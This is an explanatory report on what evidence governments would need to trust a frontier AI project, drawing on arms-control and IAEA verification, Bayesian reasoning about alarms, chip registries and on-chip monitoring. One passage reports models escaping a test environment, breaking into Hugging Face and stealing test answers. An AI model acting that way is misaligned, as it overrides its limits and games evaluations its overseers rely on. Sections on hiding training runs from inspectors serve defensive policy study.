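# What governments would need in order to trust a frontier AI project

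## What does it mean for a government to trust a frontier AI project?

A frontier AI project is a private, state or joint organisation that trains and runs some of the world's most capable AI systems. Governments buy from these projects, test their systems before release and argue with one another about how fast the projects should advance. In each case, a government has to decide how far it can believe what a project, or the state behind it, reports about the project's work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed judging such a project by whether it is legitimate, secure, safe, non-adversarial, peaceful, not prone to misuse, and feasible. The evidence a government needs to apply these criteria depends on its relationship to the project.

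### How a frontier AI project works

The main input is compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply in large data centres. During training, engineers use it to gradually adjust a very large set of numbers until the system performs well at tasks such as predicting text or writing code. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Staff and outside testers then evaluate how the model behaves and what it can do, including whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Deployment means making the model available to customers or using it inside the company, which also requires chips.

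Training frontier AI takes computing on a scale unusual for the software industry. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 in 2019. He thought training could grow another ten-thousandfold by 2030, using a data centre that draws five gigawatts, roughly as much as a city of a million people. Few companies can pay for a data centre that size, and it would be hard to hide. A single manufacturer, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Much of the hope for checking AI projects rests on the size of these data centres and the small number of chip suppliers. Belfield conceded that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for his proposals.

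In late 2026, companies run the leading projects. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed a White House accord on safety controls. Nvidia is better known for the chips that many of the others use. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies, but Parrack (2026) estimated in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. The kind of allied project Belfield wanted, in which several friendly governments and companies would train models together, is still only a proposal.

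### Trust, assurance and verification

Suppose a woman is buying a used car, and the seller tells her that it has never been in a crash. If she pays because he seems honest, she has trusted him. If she first hires a mechanic to look for repaired welds, the inspection is verification, one party's check of another's claim. The mechanic's findings and the service record give her assurance, which is confidence, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. She still has to trust somebody, because the mechanic may be careless or a friend of the seller, but she relies on the seller's word for less and knows what she is relying on instead.

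Cars also show how a check can fail. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* cited the scandal as a warning about technologies much simpler than AI. A car has a narrow purpose, but the same AI system can help a chemist design a drug and help somebody else design a poison, so an inspector can establish what the system is without knowing what its owner will do with it.

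The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) draws the same distinction, between "institutional faith" and "verifiable evidence", and argues that governments should not accept the products of frontier AI entirely on faith. How much governments can verify depends on the claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that a verifier could already, or soon, confirm how much compute a developer has, where it is, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. A model's inner workings are harder to check, because even developers cannot reliably verify many of a model's properties.

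Brundage set out what an outsider would need to be confident of before calling a developer harmless to third parties:

- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that a thief could.
- Its statements about how it assesses and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate.
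- It has no present plan to harm others, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs early enough to act.

The last item is difficult because it concerns future intentions. Inspectors learn little about decisions a project makes after their visit unless someone keeps monitoring it. Brundage, writing before the 2024 US election, thought that all pre-release testing of models had so far fallen well short of this standard.

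### Four governments and their decisions

Brundage divided AI policy into a domestic and an international arena. A finer division is more useful for questions of trust, because foreign governments include allies, rivals and bystanders, which otherwise have little in common.

The host state, where the project has its headquarters, decides whether to license the project's systems and whether to buy them. It has the most power of the four, since it can demand documents, send inspectors and punish lies. The United States has used that power irregularly. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order rules out any reading of it as a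 licensing requirement. Yet within two months Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another and split it into restricted tiers (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In August the White House completed a framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system.

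The accord with the six companies followed on 29 September. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In the car sale analogy, the seller is choosing and paying the mechanic. The inspection can still be useful, as audits of company accounts show, but a government relying on it would want to know who can dismiss the auditor and who sees the findings.

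An ally decides whether to join a project or depend on it. If it depends on the project, it has to worry about losing access, which the host does not. Brundage observed that a country can hardly prove it will keep a promise of long-term access to AI running in its data centres. Conner found it unclear whether the unpublished American framework allows companies to share models with foreign governments at all. An ally also can't simply adopt the host's test results. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. But *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that officials there were recently told to report informally to a White House office. An ally may well think the centre's scientists are competent and still wonder who edits their conclusions.

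A rival government decides whether to tolerate the project, bargain over it or resist it, for instance by racing to catch up. The obvious rival is China for an American project and the United States for a Chinese one. Promises do little to reassure a rival, because a planner in Beijing who accepts something like Parrack's nine-to-one estimate has to prepare for what that much compute could do, whatever the companies that own it intend.

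Most governments have no frontier AI project of their own, so they decide whether to accept or object to one run by others. Their influence comes from their votes at the United Nations, their markets and sometimes land and power for data centres. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", and Türkiye's president called for a UN convention. These governments want access and a say in the rules, so they could still object to a project even if they were completely satisfied that it was safe.

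### One claim, and the evidence each government would want

The meaning of the claim "no secret training run is under way" depends on whom the run would be secret from. Belfield treated secret runs as a central danger, since nobody outside the project has tested a model that hasn't been announced.

The host state's concern is that the company might be hiding something. Belfield proposed making companies announce large runs in advance, then comparing the announcements with reports from the data centres. In one technique he described, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. All of this depends on the host state's power to compel compliance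 and on a register of where the chips are.

An ally also has to consider that the host may know about the run and be keeping quiet, perhaps because the model is for its armed forces. A certificate from the host's regulator would not help, so the ally would want to see the underlying records or have its own people in the building. If it has joined the project as a partner, it could ask for a place on the body that approves each run.

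The rival assumes that the company and the host are both lying and may have rigged the measuring equipment, so audits that need cooperation and some trust are too weak. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded that rivals would need hardware that detects tampering, and that several countries would have to examine that hardware for hidden back doors. This would cover only the data centres that the rival knows about. Brundage warns that a secret data centre built from black-market chips might escape, and the UN scientists pointed out that a developer could also rent capacity in another country. The rival therefore has to ask about the whole stock of chips, and would add its own intelligence and, as Brundage proposes, paid informants. It would also be asking to look inside the facilities that the host most wants to protect from the rival.

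A state without a frontier AI project may have neither the specialists to interpret such data nor the satellites to gather its own. Its best evidence would come from an international body in which it has a say and whose findings its own scientists can read. A joint statement by Washington and Beijing that each was satisfied with the other might reassure it about an arms race, but might equally look like two large powers shutting other states out.

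Evidence good enough for a rival government would usually satisfy the host government too, but not the other way around. The evidence a rival needs would also cost the most to produce and reveal the most about the project, which is a reason not to demand it where a regulator's audit would be enough.

### Where the question comes from

Belfield, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, explored four institutions for governing frontier AI in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025. Access to advanced chips would be the reward for taking part. The first is domestic regulation, under which companies planning training runs above a set amount of compute (then commonly 10^26 operations) would notify the government, submit risk assessments, accept data centre audits and pass independent tests before release. The second is an International AI Agency, modelled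 on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would set common standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of the technology. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

The fourth is the allied project, a partnership of governments and companies led by the United States. The criteria come from Belfield's argument for preferring it to a project run by a large technology company or a single state. He contended that it could be more legitimate, more secure, safer and better on the rest of the list. The same questions apply to any project, so a reader who doubts his ranking can still use the list. The first three institutions matter because they would produce much of the evidence needed to judge a project against the criteria.

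Belfield expected the 2024 reporting requirements to expand gradually into requirements for audits and prior approval. Developments in the United States have been less orderly, with voluntary pledges alongside sudden restrictions.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, had escaped from a closed test environment. They reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. A government that relied on checking models at release would have learned about the prototype too late, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

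Later that month, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures in late July, and more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a US congressman's declaration of support. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How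 to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, together. They did not ask any company to slow down at once, and their signatures commit no employer to anything. According to Nolan, a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less careful competitors, so each wants a neutral party to confirm that the others are slowing too. This reasoning is familiar from arms control, and governments are in the same position towards one another. If nobody can verify a pause, every participant has to take its competitors' word, which the signatories thought was too risky for the companies.

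By September Amodei had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive proposed to slow. The objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a company in the lead has an interest in the rules, and outsiders cannot tell from an essay whether the rules serve anyone else.

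In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One principle, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that evaluators should work inside the companies with access like that of employees. This would give a host government a much closer view than a test before release. A foreign government would first ask who employs the evaluators.

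## What does each criterion demand, and how much certainty is enough?

Before an inspector can check whether a project is "safe" or "legitimate", somebody has to turn those words into claims that could be shown to be false. How sure a government needs to be of each claim depends on what it would lose if the claim were false and whether it would find out in time to respond.

### The seven definitions

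Belfield calls a project legitimate if people can and do widely accept it as fair, appropriate or right, and if it spreads the benefits of advanced AI broadly. He thought AI might change society so deeply that the project would need democratic consent. A secure project has enough physical, personnel and computer security to keep its systems from people who might misuse them. A safe project deploys an advanced system only after rigorous tests show that it is aligned (pursues the goals its makers intended) and will not cause a catastrophic accident. A government would have to extend that definition of safety to models still under test, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

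A non-adversarial project avoids a race in which competitors take shortcuts on security, and it may even coordinate with those competitors. A peaceful project does not run a serious risk of causing instability or war, for instance by alarming a state that sees the technology as a threat. In a project that is not prone to misuse, the people who run the systems are unlikely to use them to manipulate or control others, concentrate power or erode democracy. A feasible project has a reasonable chance of happening.

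Security and misuse both concern harmful use, but security deals with use by thieves and Belfield's misuse criterion with use by the people in charge of the project. Racing and war are also separate problems. Two companies in one country can race without any danger of war, and a project with no competitors might still frighten a neighbouring state.

### From criteria to claims

The table restates each criterion as two claims that a project or its host might make. Some claims are about present facts, which records or an inspection can settle. Some are about absences, things that do not exist or have not happened. Others are promises about future conduct, or value judgements, which depend on what people consider fair or acceptable.

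| Criterion | Claim | Kind | Type of evidence | Likely verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The legislatures of the participating countries have approved the project | Present fact | Laws, votes, published terms | Courts, press, any government |
| Legitimate | The project shares its benefits fairly | Value judgement | Records of who gets access, and at what price | Legislatures, an international body |
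| Secure | The defences would stop a stated kind of attacker, such as a criminal gang or a foreign state | Present fact | Security inspections, staged break-ins | Host's security agencies, cleared auditors |
| Secure | Nobody has already copied the model weights | Absence | Access logs, intelligence | Host's security agencies |
| Safe | Every deployed model passed the declared tests | Present fact | Test results; a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use | Government testers, independent evaluators |
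| Safe | No untested model is at work inside the project | Absence | Records of what the chips are running, staff interviews | Evaluators on site |
| Non-adversarial | The project will not drop tests to overtake a rival | Promise | Binding rules, penalties, past conduct | Regulator, a neutral auditor |
| Non-adversarial | The project tells its competitors about serious dangers it finds | Present fact | Records of warnings sent and received | Competitors, regulator |
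| Peaceful | No hidden cluster of chips is training a military model | Absence | Chip inventories, satellite images, intelligence | Rival governments, an international body |
| Peaceful | The host will not use the systems to attack other states | Promise | Treaties, visible military preparations | Rival governments |
| Not prone to misuse | No one person can redirect the systems alone | Present fact | Access controls, company rules, trial requests | Auditors, a legislative committee |
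| Not prone to misuse | No model has a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group | Absence | Training records, tests of the model | Independent evaluators |
| Feasible | The project has the money, chips and electricity it needs | Present fact | Budgets, contracts, construction | Finance ministries, partners |
| Feasible | The partners will keep paying | Promise | Treaty terms, money already committed | Partner governments |

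Few of these kinds of evidence would convince a sceptic on their own. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. She attributes much of the agency's success to comparing what a state reports with what inspectors collect, and comparing both with news reports, trade data and other outside information. For AI, she thinks a public database of such outside information would be the easiest tool to build, because nobody has to consent to it. Compulsory lists of data centre hardware would be harder, because they need an authority with the power to demand them.

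### Why absences and promises are the hardest to verify

A project can prove it has a powerful model by demonstrating it. Proving that it has no second, more powerful model is much harder, because the inspector would have to look everywhere such a model might be. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe three partial remedies. Verifiers can start from what a state has declared, look separately for things it has left out, and count an input that exists in limited quantity. If a country has a million advanced chips and verifiers can account for 980,000 of them, a hidden training run could use at most 20,000 of the known chips. This limit doesn't hold if the country has a secret factory or a smuggling route, so verifiers also need confidence in the original count.

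According to the IAEA, its safeguards once focused primarily on the facilities that states had declared. After discovering undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that had accepted full safeguards, it began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1999 it concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a particular state was in peaceful use. To reach such a conclusion, the agency must evaluate everything it knows about the state and find no indication of hidden material or activity. This is weaker than proof that nothing is hidden, and its strength depends on how likely the inspectors were to detect hidden material or activity if there was any.

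Promises are also difficult to verify because the evidence does not exist yet. According to Harack and colleagues, a state could not verify an agreement solely about beliefs or intentions, even in theory. A state can check a promise about conduct only when the conduct is due. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011) describes an extreme case. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. They never agreed which warheads counted, and they set no limits for the years before that date, so neither side could violate the agreement until then.

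A government can often replace a promise with a present fact that makes the promise harder to break. Outsiders cannot check today whether the promise "We will never use this model to spy on citizens" will be kept, but they can check whether the law requires a judge's approval for such use and whether the system sends an outside body a record that the operators cannot edit. A later government could repeal the law, but if it had to do so in public, opponents would have some warning.

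Value judgements remain even when all the facts are known. Auditors can establish which countries received access to a model and what they paid, but two honest governments could accept all the auditors' findings and still disagree about whether the terms were fair. That decision belongs to a legislature, or to an international body whose authority both governments accept.

### When the criteria conflict

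The secrecy that helps keep a project secure also makes it harder to establish its legitimacy. Belfield's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The government hid part of the money in an account that the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress did not know about. Because voters did not know about the project, they could not consent to it, and there was no public debate about whether to build or use the bomb. A frontier AI project could reduce this conflict by publishing its rules, budget and test results while keeping the model weights and the details of its defences secret. Governments tend to keep more than this secret. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged in 1985 that Cold War governments had kept far too much about verification secret, which left the public to judge compliance from leaks and guesswork.

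Safety can also conflict with security. Belfield expects independent testers to need controlled access to a model, and perhaps to its weights. But each person given access is someone a foreign intelligence service could bribe.

The non-adversarial and peaceful criteria can also conflict, though less obviously. Belfield argues that a project with a clear lead would be under less pressure to race and could spend longer on security and safety. But a rival may see that lead as a threat. Harack and colleagues warn that states have an incentive to start a preventive war when they expect a major shift in military power, so the same lead could also make war more likely.

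Verification can also expose information that a country wants to keep secret. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the same cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. A monitor checking one training run might learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing. Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that it should show whether the inspected party is complying without exposing anything else, and that party should be able to confirm what the monitors collected. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

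Averaging a project's scores would hide these conflicts. If a project tests its models very well but leaves the weights unprotected, the tests provide little assurance, because a thief can run the stolen model without the project's safeguards. A government would do better to set a minimum for each criterion and allow trade-offs only above those minimums.

### Adequate verification

Arms controllers have argued for decades about how much certainty is enough. Woolf, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, accepts that no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations, because a government that lets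 a rival cheat openly suffers politically even when the cheating is militarily harmless.

Woolf found that the two standards looked much alike in practice. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a militarily useful force for long.

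SIPRI concluded that the older standard was the only one that could keep a verification system working. A system designed to catch everything collects so many ambiguous incidents that it creates suspicion instead of confidence. Politics can also change how governments judge the same evidence. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with the arms-limitation agreements of the 1970s, but the Reagan administration emphatically rejected those reports.

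The amount of doubt a government accepts is partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. The negotiators never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

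### How large a violation, and how soon?

Applying the standard requires deciding what size of violation matters and how quickly inspectors must find it. The IAEA has decided both, though its task differs from arms control. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish the two. The IAEA confirms that civilian nuclear programmes within states stay civilian, while arms control verification lets states check one another's compliance with an agreement. Panda and McKeon complain that people who apply nuclear precedents to AI often treat the two as interchangeable.

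The IAEA measures size by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore calculates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the American figure. The agency is short of money, so member states treat the number as a political matter.

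The timeliness goal sets the required speed of detection. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, explains it as detecting the loss of a significant quantity within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. The usual goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, such deadlines assume that the state already has every facility it needs to convert the material, has tested its processes, and has built and assembled the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

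For AI, the nearest thing to a significant quantity is an amount of training compute. The common threshold in 2024 was 10^26 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it, and 100,000 chips about 29 days. A monthly inspection would probably catch the slower run in progress and might just catch the faster one. If better algorithms produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the larger cluster would finish in about three days, and a monthly inspection would probably miss the run.

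The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink like this, so an AI threshold would need regular revision. It would also miss some dangers because, as Daley notes, a model can gain new capabilities without a new training run by using more compute when it answers. A developer may also be able to use a model as soon as it has one. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

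A government has to watch more than training compute. For stolen weights, the significant quantity is a single copy, and the theft has to be detected before that copy leaves the building. Unfair sharing of benefits develops over months or years, and a legislature can correct it, so an annual audit may be enough. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A host government could set deadlines like these for its own companies, and learn which ones work, long before a treaty required them.

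### What an alarm is worth

A government needs more than a detection rate to judge how much to believe an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that officials think there is a 5% chance that a project is violating a rule. Their check detects 90% of violations but raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where the project is complying.

Among 1,000 projects in that position, 50 would be violating the rule, and the check would catch 45 of them. It would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 projects that comply. Of the 140 alarms, 45 would be genuine, so an alarm raises the chance of a violation from 5% to about 32%. Of the 860 projects with a clean result, five would be violators, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

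Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of that result if violating ÷ chance of that result if complying)

The odds of a violation start at 1 to 19. A violator is nine times as likely as a complier to trigger an alarm (90% against 10%), so an alarm raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. A complier is nine times as likely as a violator to produce a clean result, so a clean result lowers the odds to 1 to 171, a probability of about 0.6%.

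About two in three alarms here are false, even though the check is fairly good, because most projects comply. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would usually punish complying projects. If it ran ten independent checks a year on a complying project, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65%. An alarm should normally lead to a closer inspection by a different method. Suppose that second check has the same error rates and fails for unrelated reasons. If it also raises an alarm, the chance of a violation rises to about 81%, which might justify a penalty.

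The 90% detection rate has to be calculated over all violations, including those the check could not detect. A monitor that is almost perfect inside declared data centres may have little chance of detecting an undeclared one, and its clean results are then much weaker evidence that no secret run exists.

### Should governments plan for the worst?

Panda and McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They recognise that governments find this harder the more damage a technology could do. American planners never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In AI, the corresponding fears are that a superintelligent system will escape control and that an adversary will cross some important threshold first.

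The arithmetic supports their warning. A planner who starts out 95% confident that a rival is cheating will still put the chance at about 68% after the same check finds nothing. No inspection that the rival could plausibly accept would reassure him. Daley describes opponents of a complete nuclear test ban reasoning this way. A state could in principle muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents assumed conditions that made it easy and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the ban.

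A serious objection is that the standard of adequate verification assumes a government can respond to a violation and offset the harm. A single hidden missile would not have decided the Cold War. But Daley allows that a large enough lead in frontier AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage, and an AI system that escaped human control might be impossible to recover. If the first serious violation could do irreversible harm, 0.6% may be too high.

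The chance of a violation that a government can tolerate depends on the stakes. Suppose that acting on a suspicion, perhaps by ending an agreement, would prevent the harm from a violation but do some harm itself. If an undetected violation would do ten times as much harm as acting, a government should act once the chance of a violation exceeds 10%. It would act after an alarm and hold back after a clean result, so the check is useful. If the violation would do a thousand times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the government should act even after a clean result, so the single check makes no difference to its decision.

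That is a reason to improve the checks, and only sometimes a reason to assume the worst. Two clean results from independent checks would bring the chance down to about 0.06%, below the stricter threshold. Independence matters a great deal because a secret data centre that escapes one kind of inspection may also escape another. Satellite images and informants are less likely to fail for the same reason than two audits of the same company records are.

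Ending an agreement does not remove the danger either, although the example assumed that it would. If a rival would openly train the feared system without an agreement, a 0.6% chance that it is secretly doing so under one may be a great improvement. Worst-case planners often examine how an agreement could fail more closely than what could go wrong without one.

The IAEA sets its deadlines by assuming the worst about what a state could do with diverted material, without assuming that the state has diverted any. A government assessing a frontier AI project could sensibly do the same, assuming capable engineers, efficient algorithms and a model ready for immediate use while judging the chance of cheating on the evidence. Where those assumptions leave no time to respond after training, verification has to work before or during the training run. If the project cannot offer that, no number of clean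 audits afterwards is adequate for that particular risk.

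## Can a government check a project's computing without seeing its secrets?

Information that shows what a frontier AI project is training would also help a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they studied.

Companies also face the problem of letting outsiders check their work without revealing secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluation group, close access to its work so that METR could judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the group's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information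 that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to take the evaluators' word for what was removed. A US regulator might accept that, but a Chinese official probably would not.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declaring which AI chips an organisation owns and declaring how it uses them. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based despite that danger. Declarations of use are much more sensitive because they would include model weights, training data and code. A verifier can therefore ask for a list of chips fairly directly, but needs a way to check how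 they are used without taking that information away.

Both checks have to work, because a project that wanted to hide a training run would try to get around the weaker one. Improving the stronger one would therefore add little.

### Has the project declared all its chips?

Baker and colleagues propose counting chips because the other inputs are harder to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

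In a chip registry, the manufacturer would report the serial number of every advanced chip, and each later owner would report selling, moving or scrapping it. A verifier could then compare the factory's output with the chips that owners have declared and look for any that are missing. The records would be weakest for chips sold before the registry began, which may have passed through several countries, and for chips that an owner reports as broken, though inspectors can ask to see the broken chips.

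Satellite images and electricity records may help reveal chips that were never registered. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts, and an analyst might notice the substation and the cooling plant. A cluster of 10,000 would need 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, so the analyst might well mistake it for one. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to reveal the broad shape of another state's investment in computing, but not what the computers are doing. As a precaution, they also assume that developers will learn to train large models across several distant sites with little loss of efficiency. Verifiers would then have to find many small buildings as well as a few enormous ones.

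Inspectors can test the registry by visiting a data centre and examining some of the chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing or misused, and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction *f* of the chips is misused, the probability that *n* random checks all land on compliant chips is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of chips misused and 300 checks, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. The size of the data centre hardly matters, since 300 checks work almost equally well among 50,000 chips and among a million.

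Smaller violations are harder to find. If the project misuses only 0.1% of its chips, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and the inspectors need about 3,000 checks to bring the chance back to 95%. Whether a small percentage matters depends on the total number of chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, those 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations. In a national stock of a million chips, 1% is 10,000 chips, which would take about 290 days.

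The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of catching it. If they wrongly flag 1% of compliant chips, 300 checks also have about a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A chip that runs a forbidden job one day in a hundred will usually be doing something permitted when the inspectors arrive, so they need either surprise visits or a log that the operator cannot alter.

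Sampling cannot catch a chip that is not on the list, but somebody has to install and maintain the chips in an undeclared building, and that person might talk. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes in which staff report violations confidentially to the verifier rather than to the public. They consider such programmes fairly simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. By the sampling formula, if 50 people know about a secret run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. With five people it is about 10%. The formula treats people as independent, but real accomplices would be less so, since a careful organiser would choose them for their loyalty.

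AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a project's work. As AI performs a larger share of AI research, a project could do more of its work with fewer potential witnesses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes that share as one of its quantities.

Inspectors can also interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers. This fails if the engineers involved in a cover-up lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. An employee who tells foreign inspectors about a secret state programme may risk prison, so any agreement would have to protect witnesses from their own government. Intelligence agencies can gather information without the other side's permission, but other countries find it hard to check what those agencies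 report. An ally might accept a classified briefing, but an international body would want to see the evidence.

### Six ways to learn what the declared chips are doing

A chip on the list could be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, which are largely separate sets of methods. Each layer, if fully developed, could check both the list of chips and their use. Three of the layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, and the other three use equipment.

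The on-chip layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software is an approved version. That software could record what the chip runs and sign the record with a secret key that the owner can neither read nor replace. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets the project and the verifier each supply encrypted data to a program that both have read in advance. The hardware runs exactly that program, hides each side's data from the other, and signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", the verifier learns very little else about the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

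On-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any layer. But governments would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and a rival may not. Baker and colleagues also expect that attackers could break the current versions, so governments might have to replace insecure chips before using this layer.

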